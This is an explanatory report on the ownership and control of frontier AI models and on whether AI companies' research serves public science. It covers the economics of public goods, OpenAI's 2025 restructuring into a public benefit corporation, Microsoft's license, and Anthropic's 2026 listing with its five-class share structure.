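# Who owns and controls frontier AI models, and whether their developers' research serves public science

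## What it means to own a model, and what public science is for

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build nearly all of them, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. These companies earn money by letting other people use their models. They now also use the models for their own research, and in 2026 they announced results in number theory, fluid dynamics, particle physics and molecular biology.

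Most basic research used to come from universities and public laboratories, which are funded by taxes, fees and charity and publish what they find. This research is meant to add to the reliable knowledge that anyone can use, including knowledge that nobody can sell. Companies have other purposes, which may or may not lead them to do the same work. We can better judge when they do if we know what a company owns when it owns a model, and why societies spend public money on science.

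### The layers of ownership

The claim that a company "owns" a frontier model conflates at least six things: the company, the weights, the compute, the training data, access and the outputs. The company belongs to its shareholders and answers to whoever elects the board. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model. Compute is the computing capacity that trains or runs the model. Outsiders wrote much of the training data. Access is permission to query the model on the company's terms. The outputs are what the model produces, such as an answer, a proof or a protein design.

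Compute is the clearest case of one company owning what another uses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity from the big cloud companies, according to Epoch AI, which therefore keeps separate datasets on who owns the chips and who uses them.

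Suppose a university chemist uses a Microsoft product that runs on an OpenAI model to answer a question. OpenAI trained the model, but Microsoft runs it on computers that OpenAI does not pay for and may be unable to redirect to its own research. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from such products before 2026. The training data includes the writing of people with no stake in either firm, and the chemist keeps the answer. When other companies' products use Anthropic's models, Anthropic books all the revenue, pays for the compute and gives those companies a share of the revenue.

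The weights are usually the layer that matters most to a scientist. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though its training data and code may stay private. A researcher who keeps a copy can run the same model in five years and get comparable results. Most users of frontier models have weaker access, through an API. This connection sends their questions to the company's computers and returns the answers, and the company can change the price, replace the model or close the account. Companies also use unreleased models internally, which outsiders cannot run at all. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists 95 notable models for 2025. Developers offered 45 of them through an API, withheld the training code of 80, and made the code of four open source.

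### Why knowledge is hard to sell

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others, and if it is hard to exclude people from it. A published proof fits this definition very well, because a thousand mathematicians can use it at once without paying whoever found it. This benefits the mathematicians but makes it hard to earn a living by selling proofs.

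Richard Nelson argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that private profit alone will draw less money into basic research than would be best for society. The results are valuable but unpredictable, and they often come decades later, in an industry far from the one that paid for the research, so a firm can seldom profit from them. Nelson allowed an exception for firms with a broad range of products, which are more likely to find a use for whatever they discover. The same reasoning applies to an AI company whose one model is useful in every science.

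Kenneth Arrow, in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), added two difficulties. First, a buyer cannot judge what a piece of information is worth before seeing it, and after seeing it has no need to buy. Second, any price above zero shuts out people whom the seller could have served at almost no cost, but if the price is zero, nobody pays the researcher. The usual solution is for the public to pay for the research and give the results away.

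The key quantity is appropriability, the share of a discovery's value that its maker can capture as income. Suppose a result costs C to produce and is worth V to everyone, and its maker captures a fraction a of that value. Society gains whenever V is greater than C, but a company that considers only its income from the result will go ahead only when aV is greater than C. For example, if a result is worth $100 million to the world and costs $20 million to find, a company that can capture 10% of the value would earn $10 million and lose $10 million overall, so it has good reason not to start the project.

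High appropriability therefore favors work that leads to a patentable molecule, a technique that a company can keep secret inside a product, or quick revenue. It disfavors theorems, which nobody can patent, as well as failed experiments, replications, free databases, and treatments for patients who have no money.

Open science rewards researchers with recognition for being first, not with ownership of their findings. The sociologist Robert Merton described its ethos in a 1942 essay, and *There is a Model for That* (Koth, 2025) contrasts that ethos with corporate AI. Merton named four norms: findings belong to the community ("communism"); their merit does not depend on who made them ("universalism"); scientists should not bend their work to private interest ("disinterestedness"); and every claim is open to scrutiny ("organized skepticism").

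Partha Dasgupta and Paul David put this in economic terms in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994). They argued that scientists must disclose a finding to get credit for discovering it first, so the act that earns the reward also provides the public good. A company laboratory may employ the same kind of people on the same problem, but it is a different institution because it pays them for results the company can keep. The priority system does get findings into the open, though rivals duplicate one another's work and hide it until they publish, and someone else has to pay the salaries of those who lose the race.

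Koth argues that closed models break with these norms because researchers cannot verify or reproduce the outputs without the data, the training process and the model itself. This is right about some outputs but too strong about others, so how much secrecy harms science depends a good deal on the kind of result. Whether to trust a model's prediction of how a material will behave depends partly on how the developer built the model. But anyone can confirm a formalized proof without knowing anything about the weights, because it is written in a language such as Lean that lets a computer check each step.

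A model is also knowledge, and companies have found a way around Arrow's problem when selling it. The weights are a file that costs almost nothing to copy, and one laboratory's use of them takes nothing from another's, apart from the compute. By keeping the file private and selling answers through an API, a company lets buyers try the model without giving them a copy. Pei and Huang (2025), in *Open science falling behind in the era of artificial intelligence*, attribute such closure to the pursuit of shareholder value, though they grant that fear of misuse plays a part. They also point out that openness can benefit a company. After Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models, it attracted researchers from rival laboratories, and outsiders built more than 100,000 derivative models. Pei and Huang find it paradoxical that companies know this and stay closed anyway. The companies' choice looks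 less paradoxical in terms of appropriability, because most of the value of those 100,000 models went to people other than Meta.

### Why an AI company does science

Several AI companies have used their best models to work on famous conjectures, even though they earn nothing from a theorem. By the reasoning so far, they should not do this, so the calculation must be missing a term. That term, B, is everything a company gains from doing the research other than income from the result. The company goes ahead when aV + B is greater than C.

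C has also become small in some fields. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had extended a calculation in an idealized theory of particle physics to nine "loops", or levels of precision. The physicist Lance Dixon and others had reached eight in 2023. *从物理难题到哥德巴赫猜想，头部AI公司加速挺进科学研究前沿* (吕, 2026) reports that each of the two methods used cost about $1,000 to $2,000 to run. That figure excludes the cost of training Claude and the years physicists spent building the methods it applied, but at that price even a modest B is enough.

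B can be large where V is small, so a company that follows B will do valuable science only when V happens to be large too. How often that happens depends on what B consists of, and there are five main candidates for that.

Revenue is the most obvious, and it falls under both A and B, since a company can sell tools to scientists or sell its own discoveries. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed more than 600 scientists and found that nearly half use AI every day. Anthropic launched Claude Science, a research workbench, in June 2026, and OpenAI has GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model for the life sciences. A company that sells tools to every laboratory does well when its tools are good and widely used, which is also what public science needs.

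An AI company's interests can conflict with its customers' when it pursues drug discoveries as well as selling the tools to make them. Ellis-Taitt (2026), in *AI Labs Are No Longer Just Selling Tools To Drug Developers*, describes this shift. Customers may then wonder whether to share their best ideas with their supplier. Owning drugs may not be profitable for AI companies, however. 虎嗅网's *AI公司竞相布局生命科学，但药物研发的赢家可能仍是大型制药企业* (2026), an analysis from a Chinese business news site, argues that large drug companies will capture most of the value because they hold the laboratories, the trial systems and the unpublished records of past failures. A drug usually takes ten years to get from early discovery to clinical results, and partners pay little until then. When AstraZeneca signed a deal with the Chinese firm CSPC worth up to $5.33 billion, it paid $110 million up front, about 2%. If that analysis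 is right, AI companies have a stronger financial reason to sell tools than to own drugs.

Publicity, by contrast, rewards work on famous problems. During the World Cup final in July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on social media that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about when a system of polynomial equations can be run backwards. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, reports that the post had drawn more than 39 million views by late July and remarks that it was a tweet, not a preprint. No benchmark score draws that large an audience. The pursuit of publicity serves science when the famous problem is also important and the company lets outsiders check the answer, as Anthropic did by bringing in Dixon to help verify the nine-loop result. But it gives companies little reason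 to produce an unglamorous lemma, a negative result or a patient explanation of why a proof works, even when that is the important work. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, among the highest honors in mathematics, objected in an open letter to using open problems to measure what models can do.

Research may also make the models better. Hindustan Times' *AI companies want to become frontier scientific researchers* (2026) carried the subtitle "Better AI models may be their reward". Developers improve a model by having it attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever succeeds, so they need hard tasks whose results can be checked reliably. Mathematics and programming provide such tasks, and a computer can check the results in seconds. Cao Yuan, a former DeepMind scientist who has since co-founded a company, explains in 虎嗅网's *AI for Science爆发* (2026) that physical experiments are expensive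 and slow, so each round of improvement takes far longer.

This motive leads a company to favor research that a machine can grade. It serves public science when better grading is also useful to others, for instance when the company publishes formalized proofs or pays for automated laboratories that outsiders may use. It gives the company little reason to support a thirty-year study of a forest. It also gives the company a reason to keep its successful attempts private, since rivals could train on them. Science is not the best source of such gains, and Cao says that the large companies still put programming, sales and model size first.

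Outsiders probably underrate recruitment as a motive for company research. Able scientists want hard problems and colleagues who care about them, and a company that does real science can offer both, along with compute. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI挖到最新菲尔兹奖得主，字节刚出炉的科学家计划在瞄准谁？* (2026), Jacob Tsimerman said at the 2026 Fields Medals press conference that he would next join OpenAI's safety department. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, had joined Anthropic earlier in the year. Money also matters. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* cites a reported offer by Meta of $250 million over four years to a single researcher. Recruitment helps to the extent that scientists who insist on publishing push companies toward openness, but the departments they leave lose teachers as well as researchers.

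The last motive is mission. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests, and many of their staff believe that AI will cure diseases. When that belief determines what a company does, the company's aims match those of public science almost by definition. It is hard to tell when it does, but a project that the other four motives do not explain would be good evidence. Anthropic's plan for its own laboratory to look for drugs against neglected diseases comes fairly close, since these diseases are neglected because their patients cannot pay. But the plan is also good publicity, and Anthropic could drop it more easily than it could drop a contract.

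### How model building moved to companies

This would matter less if universities could still build comparable models, as they could for decades. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research* describes a long-standing division of labor between universities and industry, which a few companies eroded because they had more data, computing power and staff.

The standard measure of AI research's shift toward industry comes from a paper that Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published in *Science* in 2023. Eastwood's *Study*, an article for MIT's business school, gives the main figures. By then companies were producing the year's largest AI model 96% of the time and the leading benchmarks 91% of the time. Their models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. About 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry, up from 20% two decades before.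 In 2021 the US government's civilian agencies allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research, as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

More recent counts show no recovery in universities' share. Companies built 87 (91.6%) of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025. Companies and universities built five more together, and universities built one on their own. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

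The 2023 paper's 96% covers the largest models and the newer 91.6% covers notable ones, so the difference doesn't show a decline. The newer figure also rests on a list hand-picked by Epoch AI. According to Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication*, Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it advanced the state of the art, drew many citations, had historical significance, had over a million monthly users or cost over a million dollars to train. The last two criteria favor companies. A count of all AI research would be less lopsided, but the conclusion would hardly change for frontier models, which cost far more than a million dollars.

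Thompson compares the situation with drug research, where universities and companies share the work about evenly. Universities can find a new drug target at reasonable cost, and companies can then pay for the clinical trials. Work on a frontier model is harder to divide, because each new capability has to be added to the whole existing model, which the company owns. Thompson does not vilify industry's strength, since it brings cheaper and better products. Meta and Google also gave away PyTorch and TensorFlow, programming tools that academic researchers use everywhere. The worry is about work that is useful but unprofitable. For example, auditing a company's model for fairness may require building another model for comparison, which few universities can do.

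A university that subscribes to a frontier model gets only access to it, on terms the company may change. Scientists can use instruments they did not build, as astronomers do with telescopes, but an observatory that buys a telescope owns it.

### Five questions for the cases

Whether a given piece of corporate research serves public science depends on particulars, and five questions bring most of them out.

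1. Who chooses the problem? In public science a researcher usually proposes it and other researchers decide whether to fund it. A company may choose by the motives above. It may also have an influence where it funds nothing. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study of 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT, found that scientists exploring a new direction often ask the model to propose what to investigate.

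2. Who can use the tool? The answers run from anyone with a computer large enough, through paying or approved customers, to employees only. Two equally good mathematicians may now have very different chances at the same conjecture, depending on who employs them.

3. Who can check the result? A reader can check a proof from the page, given time. A claim from biology may need a laboratory, and a claim about how little help the model had may need the company's own logs. Checking is already in short supply: the scientists in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a large demand for verification.

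4. Who gets the credit and the property? These can go to different people, since authorship of a paper conveys no patent. Priority is the wage of open science, so it matters that AI companies present their systems as discoverers and not as instruments like a microscope, a habit that MITテクノロジーレビュー's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* examines. A microscope's manufacturer gets no share of the credit for what a biologist sees through it. The owner of a "discoverer" might.

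5. Who bears the costs? The price of running a model is only part of the bill. Somebody trained the scientists, collected the data and built the methods, and somebody has to test what the model suggests. Google DeepMind researchers expect physical resources and validation to hold back AI-driven science more than any shortage of ideas, as Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports. If companies supply the ideas and public laboratories do the testing, the public may end up paying for the expensive half.

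## OpenAI's change from a nonprofit laboratory to a public benefit corporation

OpenAI began as a charity. Unlike Google, a charity has no shareholders, and its directors must serve its stated purpose. If they don't, a state attorney general can sue them on the public's behalf. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI added a business in 2019, and that business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares in October 2025.

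### The promises of 2015 and the cap of 2019

Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever introduced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research company whose backers included Sam Altman and Elon Musk. They wrote that OpenAI would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. The certificate of incorporation said only that OpenAI would seek to open-source its technology "when applicable". Most of these commitments were unenforceable, but they described a laboratory that intended to reward disclosure, as open science does.

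OpenAI gave up most of that openness while the nonprofit was still fully in charge. In its 2018 Charter, it warned that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, architecture and training data, citing both safety and competition, which mattered because it had products to sell.

OpenAI needed more compute than donors would pay for, so in March 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Investors in this "capped-profit" company could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the multiple at 100 for the first round and expected to set it lower for later ones.

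An investor who put $10 million into the first round could receive at most $1 billion. If the investor's share of the profits came to $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. The investor would keep all of a $400 million share, because it was below the cap. The cap would therefore benefit the public only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, which is the outcome its founders were worried about.

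### November 2023

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had the legal right to do this, and Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no vote. But most of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

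The nonprofit legally owned the company, but its directors did not control the staff or the computers rented from Microsoft, without which the company was worth little. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the effort to restructure OpenAI to this episode. The Decoder reports that Sutskever and Jan Leike, two of OpenAI's leading researchers, left in the months that followed and warned that growth was taking priority over safety.

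### The settlement of October 2025

OpenAI first proposed ending the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review on October 9, 2024, and hired outside lawyers and an investment bank to examine the terms. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. Jennings and California Attorney General Rob Bonta pressed for a different plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI announced one that kept the nonprofit in control. Both attorneys general agreed not to object, and the change took effect on October 28, 2025.

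The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares at closing, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held 47%. The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at about $500 billion. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. The warrant will give it significant additional equity only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

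The Foundation's power over the board comes from a special class of stock, Class N, rather than from its 26% stake. This stock gives the Foundation alone the right to appoint the Group's directors. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed with Bonta's office, the Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell the company or its main assets, and, with narrow exceptions, to issue other shares that can vote for directors. The memorandum calls the power to appoint directors "sole" but does not use that word for the power to remove them, so other shareholders may be able to force a director out, though they could not choose the successor. The Foundation's board may also give up the Class N stock, but it must notify the attorney general at least 21 days beforehand.

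The firmest conditions concern safety. On safety and security issues, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Page Hedley, a former employee who campaigned against the restructuring, called these two provisions "silver linings", according to Obsolete's critical account, *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

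The weak point is that the two boards overlap. At closing the Foundation had eight directors, including Altman, and all but Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the Group's board. The conditions required a second director to leave the Group's board within a year, but most of the Foundation's directors would still sit on the board they oversee. California's remedy is yearly training on the directors' separate duties, given by outside counsel and the Group's own chief compliance officer.

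None of the memorandum's 28 clauses obliges OpenAI to publish its research, though the Group must report publicly each year on progress toward its mission. One clause could still matter a good deal to science, because it requires the Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, any services it reasonably needs for its mission, including access to advanced research, models and staff. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The Foundation could therefore ask to use an unreleased model to study a disease that no paying customer cares about. Any such arrangement must preserve the value of OpenAI's intellectual property, which probably rules out giving the model's weights to a university.

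### What Microsoft may use

Microsoft's shares do not let it appoint directors, but it has a long license to OpenAI's technology, which no other shareholder is known to have. The terms that Microsoft (2025) announced with the restructuring let it use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, would end in 2030 or when an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first.

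In that agreement, "research" includes unreleased models, which OpenAI can use to reach results before outside scientists do. Microsoft, unlike the public, negotiated rights to these models. The same announcement stated that OpenAI "is now able to" release open-weight models that meet certain capability criteria. Its freedom to release such models had evidently depended partly on its contract with Microsoft.

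The two companies loosened the arrangement in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) says that its license still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and that OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider. The announcement does not mention the research rights. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft through 2030, up to an undisclosed total. OpenAI's payments are 20% of revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The payments no longer stop if OpenAI reaches AGI (Directions on Microsoft, 2026), so neither company's income now depends on when someone declares AGI.

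### Ownership in late 2026

After the restructuring, OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. It sought more money in the autumn. In *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, Dina (2026) described the new round as a bridge to a stock market listing. Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* that investors including SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX had provided about $11 billion by November 6, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion before the new money.

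OpenAI has struggled to raise the rest of the money. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, according to press reports, though its finance chief, Sarah Friar, disputes that the higher valuation came from OpenAI. It now wants up to $20 billion. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, cites a Financial Times report in which one adviser said that no wealthy client had shown interest. OpenAI's shares remain privately held. The company filed confidential listing papers in June, but by December it expected to list only in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

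Issuing new shares reduces existing stakes, and OpenAI's page gives the division only as of October 2025. A rough estimate, assuming all the money raised in March and November bought new shares, is that the Foundation's stake has fallen from 26% to about 22%, worth some $280 billion on paper, and Microsoft's from 27% to about 23%. The true figures could be higher if some of the March money has yet to arrive, or lower if employees have received many new shares. On the same assumption, the share price has slightly more than doubled since the restructuring. The Foundation's warrant would pay off only if the company were worth close to $6 trillion at today's number of shares.

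Selling shares does not dilute the Foundation's Class N rights. A listing would not end them either, unless the Foundation agreed to change them.

### What a public benefit corporation owes, and who can sue

The directors of an ordinary Delaware company must ultimately serve its shareholders. Delaware's 2013 law on public benefit corporations requires directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The law does not specify how much weight each should get. A director meets the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it. Almost any considered decision passes that test, including one to keep a discovery secret because it is worth money.

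The public cannot sue over how directors balance profit against the public benefit. Directors owe no legal duty to outsiders on account of their interest in that benefit, so a patient who might have gained from a withheld result cannot sue. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can, a stake worth about $25 billion at OpenAI's current valuation. For a listed company the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less, so a listing would let far more people sue.

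Shareholders would have little reason to sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's duty to the public. Most bought their shares to make money, and they would be paying lawyers to argue for lower profits. The courts would also defer to the directors on nearly every question of judgment. Unsurprisingly, such suits are rare, and judges have said little about what the duty means.

OpenAI's mission therefore relies on other enforcers. The Foundation can replace the Group's directors. The attorneys general can act against the Foundation as a charity, and California can take a breach of its memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. These powers are strongest where the conditions are specific, as they are on safety. Decisions about whether to publish a method or which scientists may use a model usually do not concern safety, so the looser duty to balance applies to them.

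Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, sued in 2024, alleging that Altman and others had betrayed its charitable mission by pursuing profit. The defendants replied that Musk had known of their plans all along, PBS reported. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. After three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found on May 18 that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

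OpenAI won because Musk sued too late, so the court did not decide whether the founders had misused the donations and broken their word to enrich themselves, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*. Musk has vowed to appeal, and the appeals court would presumably consider the deadline first.

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They are suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings about the danger to humanity. Those laws also apply to companies that were never charities, so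 the plaintiffs could win without a court deciding what OpenAI owes the public under its mission.

### The Foundation's money for science

In return for its old claim on OpenAI's profits, the public has a very rich foundation. On the day of the restructuring, Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to two areas. One is health and curing diseases, starting with open-source health datasets and funding for scientists. The other is "AI resilience", technical work to protect society from AI's risks, much as the cybersecurity industry protects networks. There was also a $50 million fund for community nonprofits.

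Companies tend to undersupply free datasets. If the Foundation pays for them on anything near this scale, it will do more for public science than most governments' AI programs. But Taylor's announcement did not include a timetable or the amount that would go to health. The conditions that Delaware and California secured also do not include the $25 billion, so the Foundation could spread the spending over decades without breaching them.

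Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in shares of a company that is not yet publicly traded, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. To spend the $25 billion it has promised, the Foundation would have to sell shares, borrow against them or find the cash elsewhere. The Chronicle reports that the Foundation has begun making grants, with a $40.5 million round that went to nonprofits in fields such as civic engagement and not to laboratories. The round amounts to less than 0.2% of the promised sum. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of critics, wonders whether the Foundation is "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk".

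### Whether the public lost by the change

Whether the nonprofit gains or loses financially from the change depends on how much OpenAI eventually pays out. Under the old rules, investors and employees would have been paid first, up to their caps, and the nonprofit would have received everything after that. Under the new rules, it receives 26% of all payouts, ignoring dilution and the warrant. It therefore does worse under the new rules if total payouts exceed about 1.35 times the capped amount. For example, if the caps added up to $1 trillion (an invented figure), the nonprofit would receive $130 billion instead of nothing from total payouts of $500 billion, but $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion from total payouts of $10 trillion.

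The public therefore gave up most of the gain from an extreme success in exchange for a solid share of an ordinary one. The warrant returns some of that gain, though OpenAI's description doesn't include the amount. The trade looks better for the public if OpenAI becomes a large, normal technology company than if it achieves its stated goal, because the cap was meant for a world in which one company's AI earns a large part of all income.

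Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. November 2023 is a partial counterexample, since the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but his return five days later somewhat supports Weissman. The new structure also gives the Foundation a reason not to intervene, because its own endowment falls if its safety committee halts a valuable release.

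OpenAI replies that it could not otherwise have paid for the work. In December 2024 it argued that investors would supply capital on the scale it needed only in exchange for conventional equity. There is good evidence for this. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) says that SoftBank reportedly made $22.5 billion in funding conditional on the restructuring. The $122 billion round followed within six months, and a charity probably could not have raised that much from donors.

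But the evidence supports a narrower claim than OpenAI's. Its first plan would have removed the nonprofit's oversight as well as the caps on investors' returns. The attorneys general refused to give up the oversight, and investors invested anyway. Nobody tested whether they would have accepted a looser cap instead of no cap.

The argument also assumes that OpenAI must stay at the frontier to achieve its mission. Lévesque (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same need for capital. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a comparison of AI companies' legal structures for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque argues that because the companies must keep raising money, they end up resolving conflicts between mission and profit in favor of profit, whatever their legal form. OpenAI's record on publishing fits that view fairly well, since it stopped disclosing how its best models worked more than two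 years before it gave up the cap.

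## Anthropic's stock market listing and who holds the votes

Anthropic, which makes Claude, went public before OpenAI did. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, so anyone with a brokerage account can now buy them. Buyers get a share of any future profits but almost no say in what Anthropic builds, who may use it or what research it publishes.

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021. It was never a charity, so no attorney general negotiated over its structure on the public's behalf, the way the attorneys general of Delaware and California did over OpenAI's.

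Anthropic's listing, together with a private share sale, raised nearly as much as OpenAI's $122 billion round in March. Anthropic (2026) sold about 1.1 billion new shares to the public at $83 each, and existing shareholders sold another 24 million, for a total of $93.5 billion. Seven technology companies (AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC) bought a further $26.0 billion of stock privately at the same price. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion after fees and the existing shareholders' portion of the proceeds.

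### Five classes of stock

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which separate the right to profits from the right to vote. It defines them on the cover of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late version of the prospectus for investors.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | 49.9% of the general vote, divided among all the shares | Yes |
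| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes, the same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote covers most of what shareholders decide, including the election of three of the seven directors. A pension fund that bought a tenth of all the Class A shares, for roughly $90 billion at the offering price, would get a tenth of 49.9%, or 4.99% of the general vote. Even if every other Class A holder sided with the fund, it would lose by 50.1 to 49.9. Anthropic warns in the filing that Class A shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter", a passage that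 Lichtenberg (2026) quotes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Selling more Class A stock doesn't reduce the founders' voting power, because their single share carries 50.1% of the general vote however many other shares exist.

The fund's votes would matter if a majority of the founders could not agree on how to use the Class F share. The Class F votes would then be split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the fund would in effect have 10% of the whole vote. The Class F share disappears once the number of founders still at the company has been below three for 90 days. Until then, according to Lichtenberg, a founder can give away 98% of their stock and keep a say in the controlling vote.

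After the listing, Amazon owned about 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google about 13.4%, all in Class N shares, which carry no general vote. If either company sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they convert to Class A and gain votes. Contracts also cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap. Amazon's stake is above its cap, so unless the contract counts shares differently, the cap did not limit its ownership.

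Founders of technology companies often keep control in this way. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the aim at Anthropic was to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. Public shareholders, including any university endowment that owns the stock, therefore cannot stop the founders from spending compute on a disease whose patients cannot pay, or make them publish a method.

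Some of the profits may still reach the public through gifts. Anthropic gave its Public Benefit Fund 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly 5% of the company's stock, according to Lichtenberg. They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Each of the seven founders owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, which adds about $110 billion in total. A tenth of all this would be about twice the yearly budget of the US National Science Foundation if it went to research, though the value depends on the share price. Giving shares away does not always mean giving up the votes. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, votes the shares of two charities.

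### The trust and the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. Together, the trust and the founders' company can therefore fill the whole board, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*.

The trust's right to appoint four of the seven directors does not guarantee it a majority. According to Zinner, one of the four appointments needs an additional approval, so the majority may depend on someone else's consent. The trust also loses its majority when one of its seats is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed the directors as of early October. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan and had left its fourth seat vacant since May. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is Anthropic's president, and Yasmin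 Razavi, elected by investors. In a three-to-three split, the charter then in force gave the chief executive the deciding vote.

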